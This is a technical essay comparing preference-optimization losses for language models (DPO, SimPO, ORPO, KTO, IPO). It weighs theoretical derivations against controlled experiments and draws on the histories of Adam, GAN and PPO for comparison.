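Under DPO's theory, a trained policy that favours the dispreferred response need not be mistaken. If the reference policy strongly favours that response, the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF may favour it too. SimPO therefore has a different goal, and its loss is not derived from a KL-regularized objective. Its practical rationale is also loose, because a model that samples one token at a time never computes an average log-probability over the response. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

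They claim that it beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Their ablations on Mistral 7B help to explain why:

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

The last row is the closest to DPO with the reference policy deleted, and it scores well below DPO. A long response has a low total probability under both policies, so DPO's ratio cancels part of the effect of length. Without the ratio or the normalization, the model wrote long, repetitive text. Dropping this step of the derivation hurt performance until Meng and colleagues replaced the ratio with length normalization.

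Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the policy near its starting point, yet the measured KL divergence stayed fairly small. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain existing knowledge. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate. SimPO also ran about 20% faster than an ordinary implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory.

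### ORPO: preferences during supervised training

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, noticed a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model only on preferred responses, the dispreferred ones became more likely as well. ORPO adds a penalty to the supervised loss to counter this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y_w) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad P(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

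In ORPO, $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the method also normalizes for length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out. Training starts from a pretrained model and needs neither a reference policy nor a separate fine-tuning stage. ORPO takes half as many forward passes per batch as DPO.

The log-odds score doesn't come from RLHF's objective. Hong and colleagues defend it by arguing that a ratio of probabilities would suppress dispreferred responses too harshly when the model is still learning the task. If $P$ is 0.4 for one response and 0.3 for the other, the log of the probability ratio is 0.29 and the log of the odds ratio is 0.44. The log of the odds ratio can therefore reach a given value with a smaller change in the probabilities.

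Their account of the gradient is less convincing. They write that dividing by $1 - P$ amplifies the gradient when a response is unlikely, but it amplifies the gradient most when the response is likely. The factor is 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9. The loss may still work well despite this error.

Hong and colleagues claim that ORPO can take 7-billion-parameter models past larger ones. Their best Mistral model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, which used DPO. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1 point, so the two are hard to separate. In more direct tests on small models, a reward model preferred ORPO's responses to DPO's this often:

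| Model size | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO's advantage grew with model size, but the largest of these models is still small. On Llama 2 7B, the supervised model and the DPO model trained from it both produced outputs that the researchers could not evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but a baseline that fails so completely is weak evidence about DPO, as the broken PPO checkpoint in the original DPO paper was about PPO.

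### KTO: good and bad responses without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. Such labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. But DPO's intractable term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, cancels only when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. KTO subtracts a reference point $z_0$ instead. In the form given in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x, y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label and

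$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log \rho_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,} \end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $\log \rho_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. This choice keeps part of DPO's algebra. At RLHF's optimum, $\beta(\log \rho(y) - z_0)$ equals the reward of $y$ minus the policy's average reward, because $\log Z$ appears in both terms and cancels. In the two-response example with rewards of 1 and 0, where the optimal policy answers A 88.1% of the time, this difference is 0.119 for A and −0.881 for B.

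The optimum is different, however. Suppose each comparison in that example is split into one desirable and one undesirable response, so that 73.1% of A's labels and 26.9% of B's are desirable. With β at 0.5 and equal weights, the KTO loss keeps falling as the policy approaches always answering A, just as it would if the preference for A were unanimous.

Ethayarajh and colleagues justify KTO's loss function with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge gains and losses against a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from it, and feel losses more strongly than gains. Kahneman and Tversky's formula raises the size of a gain or loss to the power 0.88 and multiplies losses by 2.25. KTO replaces the power with a logistic curve, because the original formula is numerically unstable in training,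 and replaces the 2.25 with the adjustable weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Meng and colleagues set both weights to 1 when they tested KTO, which gives losses no extra weight. The original formula came from experiments on monetary gambles, which may be a poor guide to how people value a chatbot's answers.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matches or exceeds DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. One of their preliminary experiments is even harder to explain with DPO's derivation. They ran a simplified, offline version of PPO that used no Bradley-Terry model or learned reward, only a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter one. However, it was sensitive to its settings, and they concluded that no loss of this general kind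 is best in all cases.

### How the losses did in a rival's experiments

The SimPO paper includes the other losses as baselines. Meng and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings for each method, which makes careless tuning a less likely explanation for the results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
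|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

In tests by the group that invented SimPO, only SimPO beat DPO. DPO beat IPO, KTO and ORPO in all four settings, which contradicts the results in the KTO and ORPO papers.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama 3 base model from 46.3% to 38.7% and SimPO lowered it to 31.5%, while ORPO raised it to 50.0%. Meng and colleagues suspect that ORPO's supervised term prevented a drop, which fits the earlier evidence that such a term keeps preferred responses likely.

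### Eight losses under one protocol

These comparisons vary the rest of the training along with the loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used the same two training stages for eight losses: supervised fine-tuning, then training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss.

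This required changes to ORPO, whose most distinctive feature had been its single training stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed its supervised term, since fine-tuning now came first, and multiplied its log-odds by a β. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, moving from one stage to two raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

They then separated two properties of a loss. One is the score it assigns to a response, which can be DPO's log-ratio or ORPO's log-odds. (SimPO's score also counts as a log-ratio if one assumes a reference policy that gives every token the same probability.) The other is whether the loss depends on the difference between two scores (pairwise) or pushes each score up or down separately (pointwise).

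Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the other scores 1. The simplest pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1)$, is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, this loss drops to 0.63, but a pairwise loss stays the same because the gap between the scores hasn't changed.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates on Arena-Hard were as follows, with an uncertainty of about 2 points each:

| Loss | Type | Reference policy | Win rate |
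|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 21.5% |
| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | No | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 13.5% |

All four pairwise losses did better than all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B. The choice of score made no consistent difference.

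The results for a 3-billion-parameter model were less clear. Seven of the eight losses won over 90% of comparisons on summarization, and the best was APO-Zero, a pointwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt, and that this waste matters only when a task is of intermediate difficulty for the model. They offer supporting experiments, but it is easy to label a task "intermediate" after seeing the results.

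These results are some evidence against the idea that DPO's performance depends on the whole derivation. Three of the pointwise losses keep DPO's log-ratio but did worse than SimPO and ORPO, which drop it. The results do favour the pairwise comparison, which is the step of the derivation where $Z(x)$ cancels. But reward models had used pairwise losses for years before DPO, so nobody needed the derivation to think of one.

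The reference policy was useful only when the initial fine-tuning used 1% to 5% of the available data. In that case, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. With full fine-tuning, SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 7.5 points in a similar test on Llama 3 8B by SimPO's inventors. KTO was not among the eight losses, so its use of unpaired labels remains untested under this protocol.

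### Twenty variants on Qwen 2.5

Li's runs on Qwen 2.5 also include the widest test of DPO's variants. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 losses, including plain DPO, using five random seeds for each, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. Only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

A separate core comparison covered fewer losses at four model sizes:

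| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. IPO led DPO by about 3 points at the smaller size and trailed it by 2.5 at the larger one.

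SimPO's low scores may be due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, a β of 0.1 makes its rewards tiny. To reach Li's margin of 0.5, the preferred response's tokens would have to be about 148 times as likely, on average, as the other's. With a β of 2, a factor of 1.28 is enough. At Li's setting, the weight on a pair barely falls as the model learns it, which makes SimPO resemble the unlikelihood loss that produced meaningless text in the DPO paper. But the setting can't fully explain the low scores, since SimPO did best at 7 billion parameters with the same β.

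SimPO's win depends on the scoring rule. The figures above use a strict rule that counts only answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule at 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and supervised fine-tuning 80.3%. SimPO therefore falls from first place to fourth. Formatting also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

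The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, while the core runs on smaller models updated every weight. Li compared the two methods at 3 billion parameters, found little difference, and concluded that model size had caused the reversal. This is plausible but not established. SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with both methods, and supervised fine-tuning scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in an earlier full run, coincidences that deserve checking. Even if the scores are correct, LoRA could matter at one size and not at another, and Li lacked the hardware to test this by updating all the weights of the largest model.

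### Reading a null result

No variant significantly beat DPO, but some may still be better. Li made 19 comparisons with plain DPO and applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0026 so that chance is unlikely to produce even one false finding. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. An uncorrected 95% interval for its advantage runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. This is some evidence that ORPO is better, though not proof.

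Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is far too optimistic. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If the other losses varied about as much, the true difference would have to be around 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold.

Another problem is that a bug kept the order of the training data the same for every seed. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Their accuracies still differ between runs, and it isn't clear why. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the core comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, where the ranking held, but did not repeat it at 7 billion. SimPO's 2-point win over DPO at 7 billion therefore rests on effectively one run of each.

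Among the near misses, the two variants with the largest gains were ORPO and DPOP, at 53.6%. The original versions of both discourage the model from making preferred responses less likely. Such likelihood displacement tends to do more harm on mathematics, so one would hope to see this pattern there. However, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than either in the core comparison, so ORPO's supervised term may account for most of its gain. Mathematics is also a narrow basis for a general ranking. After the same training, the 1.5-billion-parameter models were within half a point of each other on tests of general reasoning.

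### What the derivation can take credit for

Although SimPO and two-stage ORPO break DPO's derivation, with careful tuning both at least matched DPO on chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steps of the derivation still weren't arbitrary. Removing the reference policy without correcting for length hurt performance, as did replacing the pairwise comparison in the larger models. DPO's derivation led to a loss with several useful properties, and other researchers developed losses with similar properties in different ways.

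Rival derivations have not predicted performance any better. IPO has a more careful theory of unanimous preferences than DPO and should suit problems with definite right answers, but it beat DPO at one model size and lost at another. KTO is based on a psychological argument, yet it trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. ORPO can do well even though part of the explanation offered for it is wrong.

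These results don't refute the theorem that DPO shares RLHF's optimum, because the theorem concerns reward minus a KL penalty, while these studies mostly count correct answers or wins decided by an automated judge. A policy that moves further from the reference may win more often and still do worse on RLHF's objective. Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest to testing this when they plotted AlpacaEval 2 scores against KL divergence for Llama 3.1 8B. The pairwise losses reached higher scores than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

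## How much weight a derivation should carry

Researchers disagree about how much a derivation should count when choosing a training method, and every side can cite the history of DPO. DPO's short derivation led to a loss that worked. IPO's derivation was more careful, but its loss did worse than DPO's in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings, while SimPO, which has almost no derivation, beat DPO in all four. Three older cases in machine learning are useful for comparison because researchers have had longer to find out how useful the theory was.

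### Four views of a derivation

Some researchers treat a derivation as a guarantee within its assumptions. A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, while an experiment covers only the models, data and settings tested. The proof that DPO shares RLHF's optimum holds for any prompt and any positive β, and no new benchmark result can overturn it. Rafailov and colleagues appeal to this kind of guarantee when they call DPO "theoretically-justified". Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) do the same in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, where they try to give a popular algorithm "guaranteed convergence" while keeping its practical benefits.

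A more modest view is that derivations are good for inventing methods but useless for ranking them. There are many ways to turn comparisons into a loss, and most of them fail, so a procedure that often finds promising ones is valuable even if it proves nothing about performance. DPO's algebra, for example, supplied the weighting that the unlikelihood loss lacked. Similarly, a drug company that designs a molecule from a theory of the disease still has to run a trial, and the trial would count just as much if someone had found the molecule by accident. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) allow for this division of labour in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, where they grant that the people who generate new ideas need not be the ones who carefully collate the results.

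A derivation also lists the conditions under which a method should work, so researchers can use it to diagnose failures and decide what to repair. Song and colleagues addressed missing coverage by adding a KL term measured on the policy's own samples. Gopalan and colleagues addressed a policy too restricted to represent the optimum by adding offsets to the loss. A derivation is therefore useful even when its conditions fail, whereas a ranking of methods alone doesn't show what to change.

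Finally, some researchers think only controlled comparisons count as evidence, because every published method comes with an argument in its favour, the arguments conflict, and developers need to know what a training run will produce. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) come close to this view in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, as does Li, who calls loss functions the wrong thing to work on. Li estimates that the choice of loss is worth about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and about 50 for model size. But the 1 point is only what a developer might gain over DPO. The best and worst of Li's 20 variants differed by almost 16 points, so a bad choice of loss could still lower performance substantially.

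### Adam's faulty proof

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2015, keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. With a step size of α, it changes each weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, which gives smaller steps to weights with large gradients. Kingma and Ba reported strong experimental results and offered a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where every local minimum is global.

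Reddi and colleagues found that the proof assumes that the effective step size, $\alpha/\sqrt{v}$, never grows. In Adam it can grow, because $v$ gradually forgets a large gradient. In their counterexample, the task is to choose a number between −1 and 1. Every third gradient is large and positive, and the other two are −1. If the large gradient is 3, the three add up to 1, so the best choice is −1. Suppose that $m$ is just the latest gradient and that $v$ keeps only 10% of its old value at each step. The moves then settle into this pattern, in multiples of α:

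| Gradient | Adam divides by | Adam's move | AMSGrad's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam drifts towards 1, the worst point in the range. AMSGrad, Reddi and colleagues' proposed fix, divides by the largest $\sqrt{v}$ so far and drifts in the right direction.

The example depends on $v$ having a very short memory. Developers often have $v$ keep 99.9% of its old value at each step, and at that setting the same gradients would move Adam in the right direction, by about 0.52 per cycle. But Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed settings in the usual range, Adam fails on some convex problem.

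AMSGrad's proof also has a gap. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that it treats certain hyperparameters as equal when they are not, an error also found in the original proof for Adam. They gave a new proof and another variant, AdamX. Two later papers, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), defend the original algorithm. Their claim need not contradict the counterexamples, because Reddi and colleagues fix the hyperparameters before constructing a problem on which Adam fails. A developer can instead choose hyperparameters to suit a given problem.

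Adam stayed in use throughout. Its variant AdamW has long been the dominant optimizer for pretraining language models, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025). Li used AdamW to compare DPO variants, so even this case against new loss functions relied on an algorithm derived from one with a faulty proof.

Developers were right not to abandon Adam. The theorem covered only convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one, so the theorem would have had little bearing on their work even if the proof had been correct. Learning that the proof was wrong should therefore have barely lowered anyone's confidence in Adam, which means the proof should barely have raised it in the first place.

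The theory was more useful for diagnosis. It identified a kind of problem on which Adam struggles, where large, informative gradients are rare, and it helped explain why a long memory for $v$ works well in practice. AMSGrad repaired a real flaw, and Reddi and colleagues reported that it did as well as Adam or better in preliminary tests, but it did not become the standard choice.

### GANs with equal tuning

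A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. "Generative Adversarial Nets" described two losses for the generator. The minimax loss comes directly from treating training as a game between the networks, while the non-saturating loss changes the generator's part to give it stronger gradients. Later researchers proposed variants with their own theoretical motives. The best known is the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose training provably minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions when the discriminator is optimal and suitably smooth.

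Lucic and colleagues compared seven GANs using essentially the same architecture. They tried 100 random settings for each one on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best version 50 times. The table gives average scores for four of them on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better:

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
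|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The practical fix beat the minimax loss on every dataset. The gradient penalty, a refinement meant to stabilize WGAN, produced the best result of the seven on CelebA and the worst on MNIST.

Lucic and colleagues write that they found no evidence that any variant consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where WGAN scores better on all four datasets. Its lead on MNIST is negligible, but on the other three it is larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs.

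Their conclusion is better read as a claim about tuning effort. They also ran a smaller search, using Fashion-MNIST to narrow the range of settings and then trying only 50 settings on each dataset. Good settings for the non-saturating GAN carried over well to other datasets, but WGAN was more sensitive to the choice of settings. When the computational budget was small enough, they found no statistically significant difference between the algorithms. WGAN may therefore be the better method for a developer who can run a long search, and an ordinary choice for one who can't. A proof about an optimal discriminator doesn't show how much searching a method will need.

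Li cites the study by Lucic and colleagues as a precedent for finding that no variant beat DPO. The parallel is loose, because Lucic and colleagues tuned every variant and found that the inventors' suggested settings often weren't good enough. Li chose to run the 20 variants at their published defaults, and used a β for SimPO far below what its inventors recommend. A developer can use an untuned comparison to see which method works best without tuning, but it is weaker evidence about which derivation led to the better loss.

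### PPO and the code around it

PPO was designed as a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both algorithms are meant to stop the policy from moving too far in one update. TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence between successive policies, while PPO clips the objective. Many researchers mistakenly attributed PPO's better results to clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine changes that its inventors had barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. None of them belongs to PPO in particular, so they could be added to TRPO or taken out of PPO. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each combination on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop:

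| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Ordinary PPO outscores ordinary TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Adding the code changes to TRPO closes about half of the gap on Walker2d and 90% of it on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead on Humanoid. The Humanoid result may overstate TRPO's performance, because the search over TRPO's settings included which code changes to use, while PPO kept a standard configuration.

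There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the usual account of clipping. Clipping acts on the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's. At the start of each round of updates the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, however large. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO regularly exceeded the ratio limit during training. The KL divergence still stayed within bounds both with and without the code changes, though it followed a different course in each case.

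When they removed clipping and searched again for the best code changes, the reward was 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. The Walker2d reward was 13% lower than full PPO's, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the result when it says the version without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from full PPO. Clipping seems to help on some tasks, though usually less than the code changes do.

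The same sensitivity has appeared in later work. The survey cites one study of 250,000 agents and another that listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games. The lesson now appears in textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

The equivalence proof for DPO assumes perfect optimization of the KL-regularized objective, which nobody achieves in practice. When Xu and colleagues added three settings to PPO, it went from well below iterative DPO on programming problems to well above it. Two of those settings don't appear in DPO's derivation, so the proof can't be used to rank the two methods.

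### Mathematics that impresses reviewers

Lipton and Steinhardt explain why a paper might include a theorem that does little to support its main claim. They use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims so loosely that each seems to support the other more than it does. One symptom is the spurious theorem, which makes an experimental paper seem more authoritative without supporting its conclusions. Their examples include Adam and Steinhardt's own earlier work. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper, based on a realistic view of what persuades reviewers.

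"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" suggests that authors test whether an explanation is useful by asking if they would rely on it to predict results or to make a system work. DPO's derivation clearly helps make a system work, since the loss comes directly from the algebra. It is less useful for prediction. Because DPO and PPO share an optimum, the derivation implies that they should perform equally well under ideal conditions, but researchers have mostly observed a difference.

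Some theories about DPO's failures have led to predictions that held up in tests. Gopalan and colleagues' theory implied that their repair would help most when few of the model's weights can change, and it did in their in-domain tests. Ren and Sutherland's theory implied that fine-tuning on the worse answers first would improve DPO, which few people would have guessed. These results support the diagnostic view, although in each case the researchers who proposed the theory also ran the test.

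Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that high standards could slow research. The 2012 paper that began the boom in deep learning for image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests may not have been worthwhile. One could defend the weak PPO baselines in the original DPO paper on similar grounds. This defence is weaker for the derived losses that followed, because their inventors could compare them with DPO at modest cost.

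### An illustration in odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how far a derivation should change someone's mind. In odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{derivation})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{derivation})} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{derivation} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{derivation} \mid \text{failure})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A derivation raises the odds that a method succeeds only to the extent that successful methods are more likely than failed ones to have a derivation.

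The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 new losses, and 200 of them would beat DPO in a fair test. The odds of success for a randomly chosen loss are 1 to 4. If 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures have derivations, then 120 successes and 320 failures have one. A loss with a derivation therefore has a 27% chance of success, up from 20%. The table compares this with other kinds of evidence:

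| Evidence for a new loss (invented figures) | Share of successes with it | Share of failures with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 20% |
| A derivation, when they are optional | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A derivation, when reviewers expect one | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A win over a poorly tuned baseline | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| A win in a fair comparison | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |

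The third row puts numbers on Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint. If reviewers reward equations, people who invent bad methods will supply them too, and a derivation will be almost no evidence that a method is good. The fourth row shows that an experiment can be weaker evidence than a derivation if nearly every new method could pass it.

Nobody knows how many failed methods had derivations, because failed methods are seldom published. DPO, IPO and χPO all have derivations, so having one can't help a developer choose among them. The content of a derivation might help, though. If it predicts something that would otherwise be unlikely, and the prediction comes true, the likelihood ratio for that result can be large.

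The ratio also depends on the claim. A correct proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum is close to conclusive for that claim, but its ratio is near 1 for the claim that DPO will beat PPO on a particular dataset. Much of the disagreement about whether to trust derivations may come from people having different claims in mind. Even for the mathematical claim, some doubt is reasonable because published derivations can contain errors, as did the proofs for Adam and AMSGrad and Yang and colleagues' theorem about DPO.

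### When simplicity is evidence

Admirers of DPO often mention its simplicity, and people tend to feel that a simple argument is more likely to be right. In the 1990s, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a more limited account, in which simplicity matters because a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in its data, which makes its predictions worse. Akaike's criterion accounts for this by subtracting the number of parameters from the log-likelihood of the best fit. If a straight line with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of −105 and a curve with 10 has −100, their scores are −107 and −110, so the line should predict new data better even though it fits the old data worse.

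A short derivation isn't simple in this sense, because its length doesn't affect how easily the network overfits. DPO and PPO can train the same network, with the same number of weights. The account gives more support to Swamy and colleagues' argument for RLHF, in which a simple reward model restricts the policies that training can reach.

DPO has fewer settings than PPO, and this kind of simplicity can count as evidence about published results. Each setting gives a researcher another chance to find a combination that happens to do well on a benchmark. So if researchers search equally thoroughly, a good score from a method with two settings is less likely to be due to the search than the same score from a method with ten. Lucic and colleagues accept that their procedure favours methods with fewer settings, and consider this fair because developers face the same search.

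### How experiments mislead

Experimental results also depend on conditions, which researchers don't always state. This is a reason not to base a ranking on experiments alone, even though derivations deserve so little weight in it.

Weak baselines are the most familiar problem. Suppose accuracy across random settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 settings will be about 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 100 will be about 5.0 points above it. Researchers who try 100 settings for their own method and 5 for the baseline will therefore report an average lead of about 2.7 points even if the methods are equally good.

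Gains credited to a new method sometimes come from better tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study that traced a series of apparent improvements in language modelling to better tuning, and found that a design almost unchanged since 1997 did best once tuned properly. Inventors of alternatives to the optimizer AdamW have claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. With careful tuning, Wen and Hall found that the fastest were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. On a run that takes AdamW ten days, the first speedup would save almost three days and the second less than one.

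The number of runs matters too. In Li's comparison of variants, DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across random seeds. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 83 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Few studies of preference optimization use more than five. At 3 billion parameters, Li had two valid runs of DPO, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%. KTO scored 15.3%, between the two, so a reader can't tell from these runs which method is better.

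Repeated runs can also give false reassurance. Before Li fixed a bug in the order of the training data, three runs of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, the average was 49.08%. The bug came from a default setting in PyTorch, so other researchers may have been much too confident in the differences they reported.

Even a careful comparison may not hold at another scale, as SimPO's change of rank in Li's runs suggests. Wen and Hall report that two optimizers can also swap places within a single run as the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through training may pick the wrong one. The choice of test adds to the uncertainty. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides quality determine which algorithm appears superior.

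These problems weaken the case for counting only controlled comparisons as evidence. Li's roughly 240 runs cost only about $705 in computing time, so almost any research group can now afford small comparisons. But rankings seem least likely to carry over from small models, and few groups can afford to repeat 83 runs at the size that a large company would deploy. To apply a result from a 7-billion-parameter model to one ten times as large, a developer has to rely on a theory, even if an unwritten one, of why one method won.

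An experiment can test such a theory if it varies the supposed cause along with the method, as Engstrom and colleagues did when they moved the code changes from PPO to TRPO. For DPO, researchers could take one condition in the derivation, such as coverage, and train DPO and PPO on datasets that differ only in how well they meet it. If poor coverage explains PPO's lead, the lead should shrink as coverage improves.
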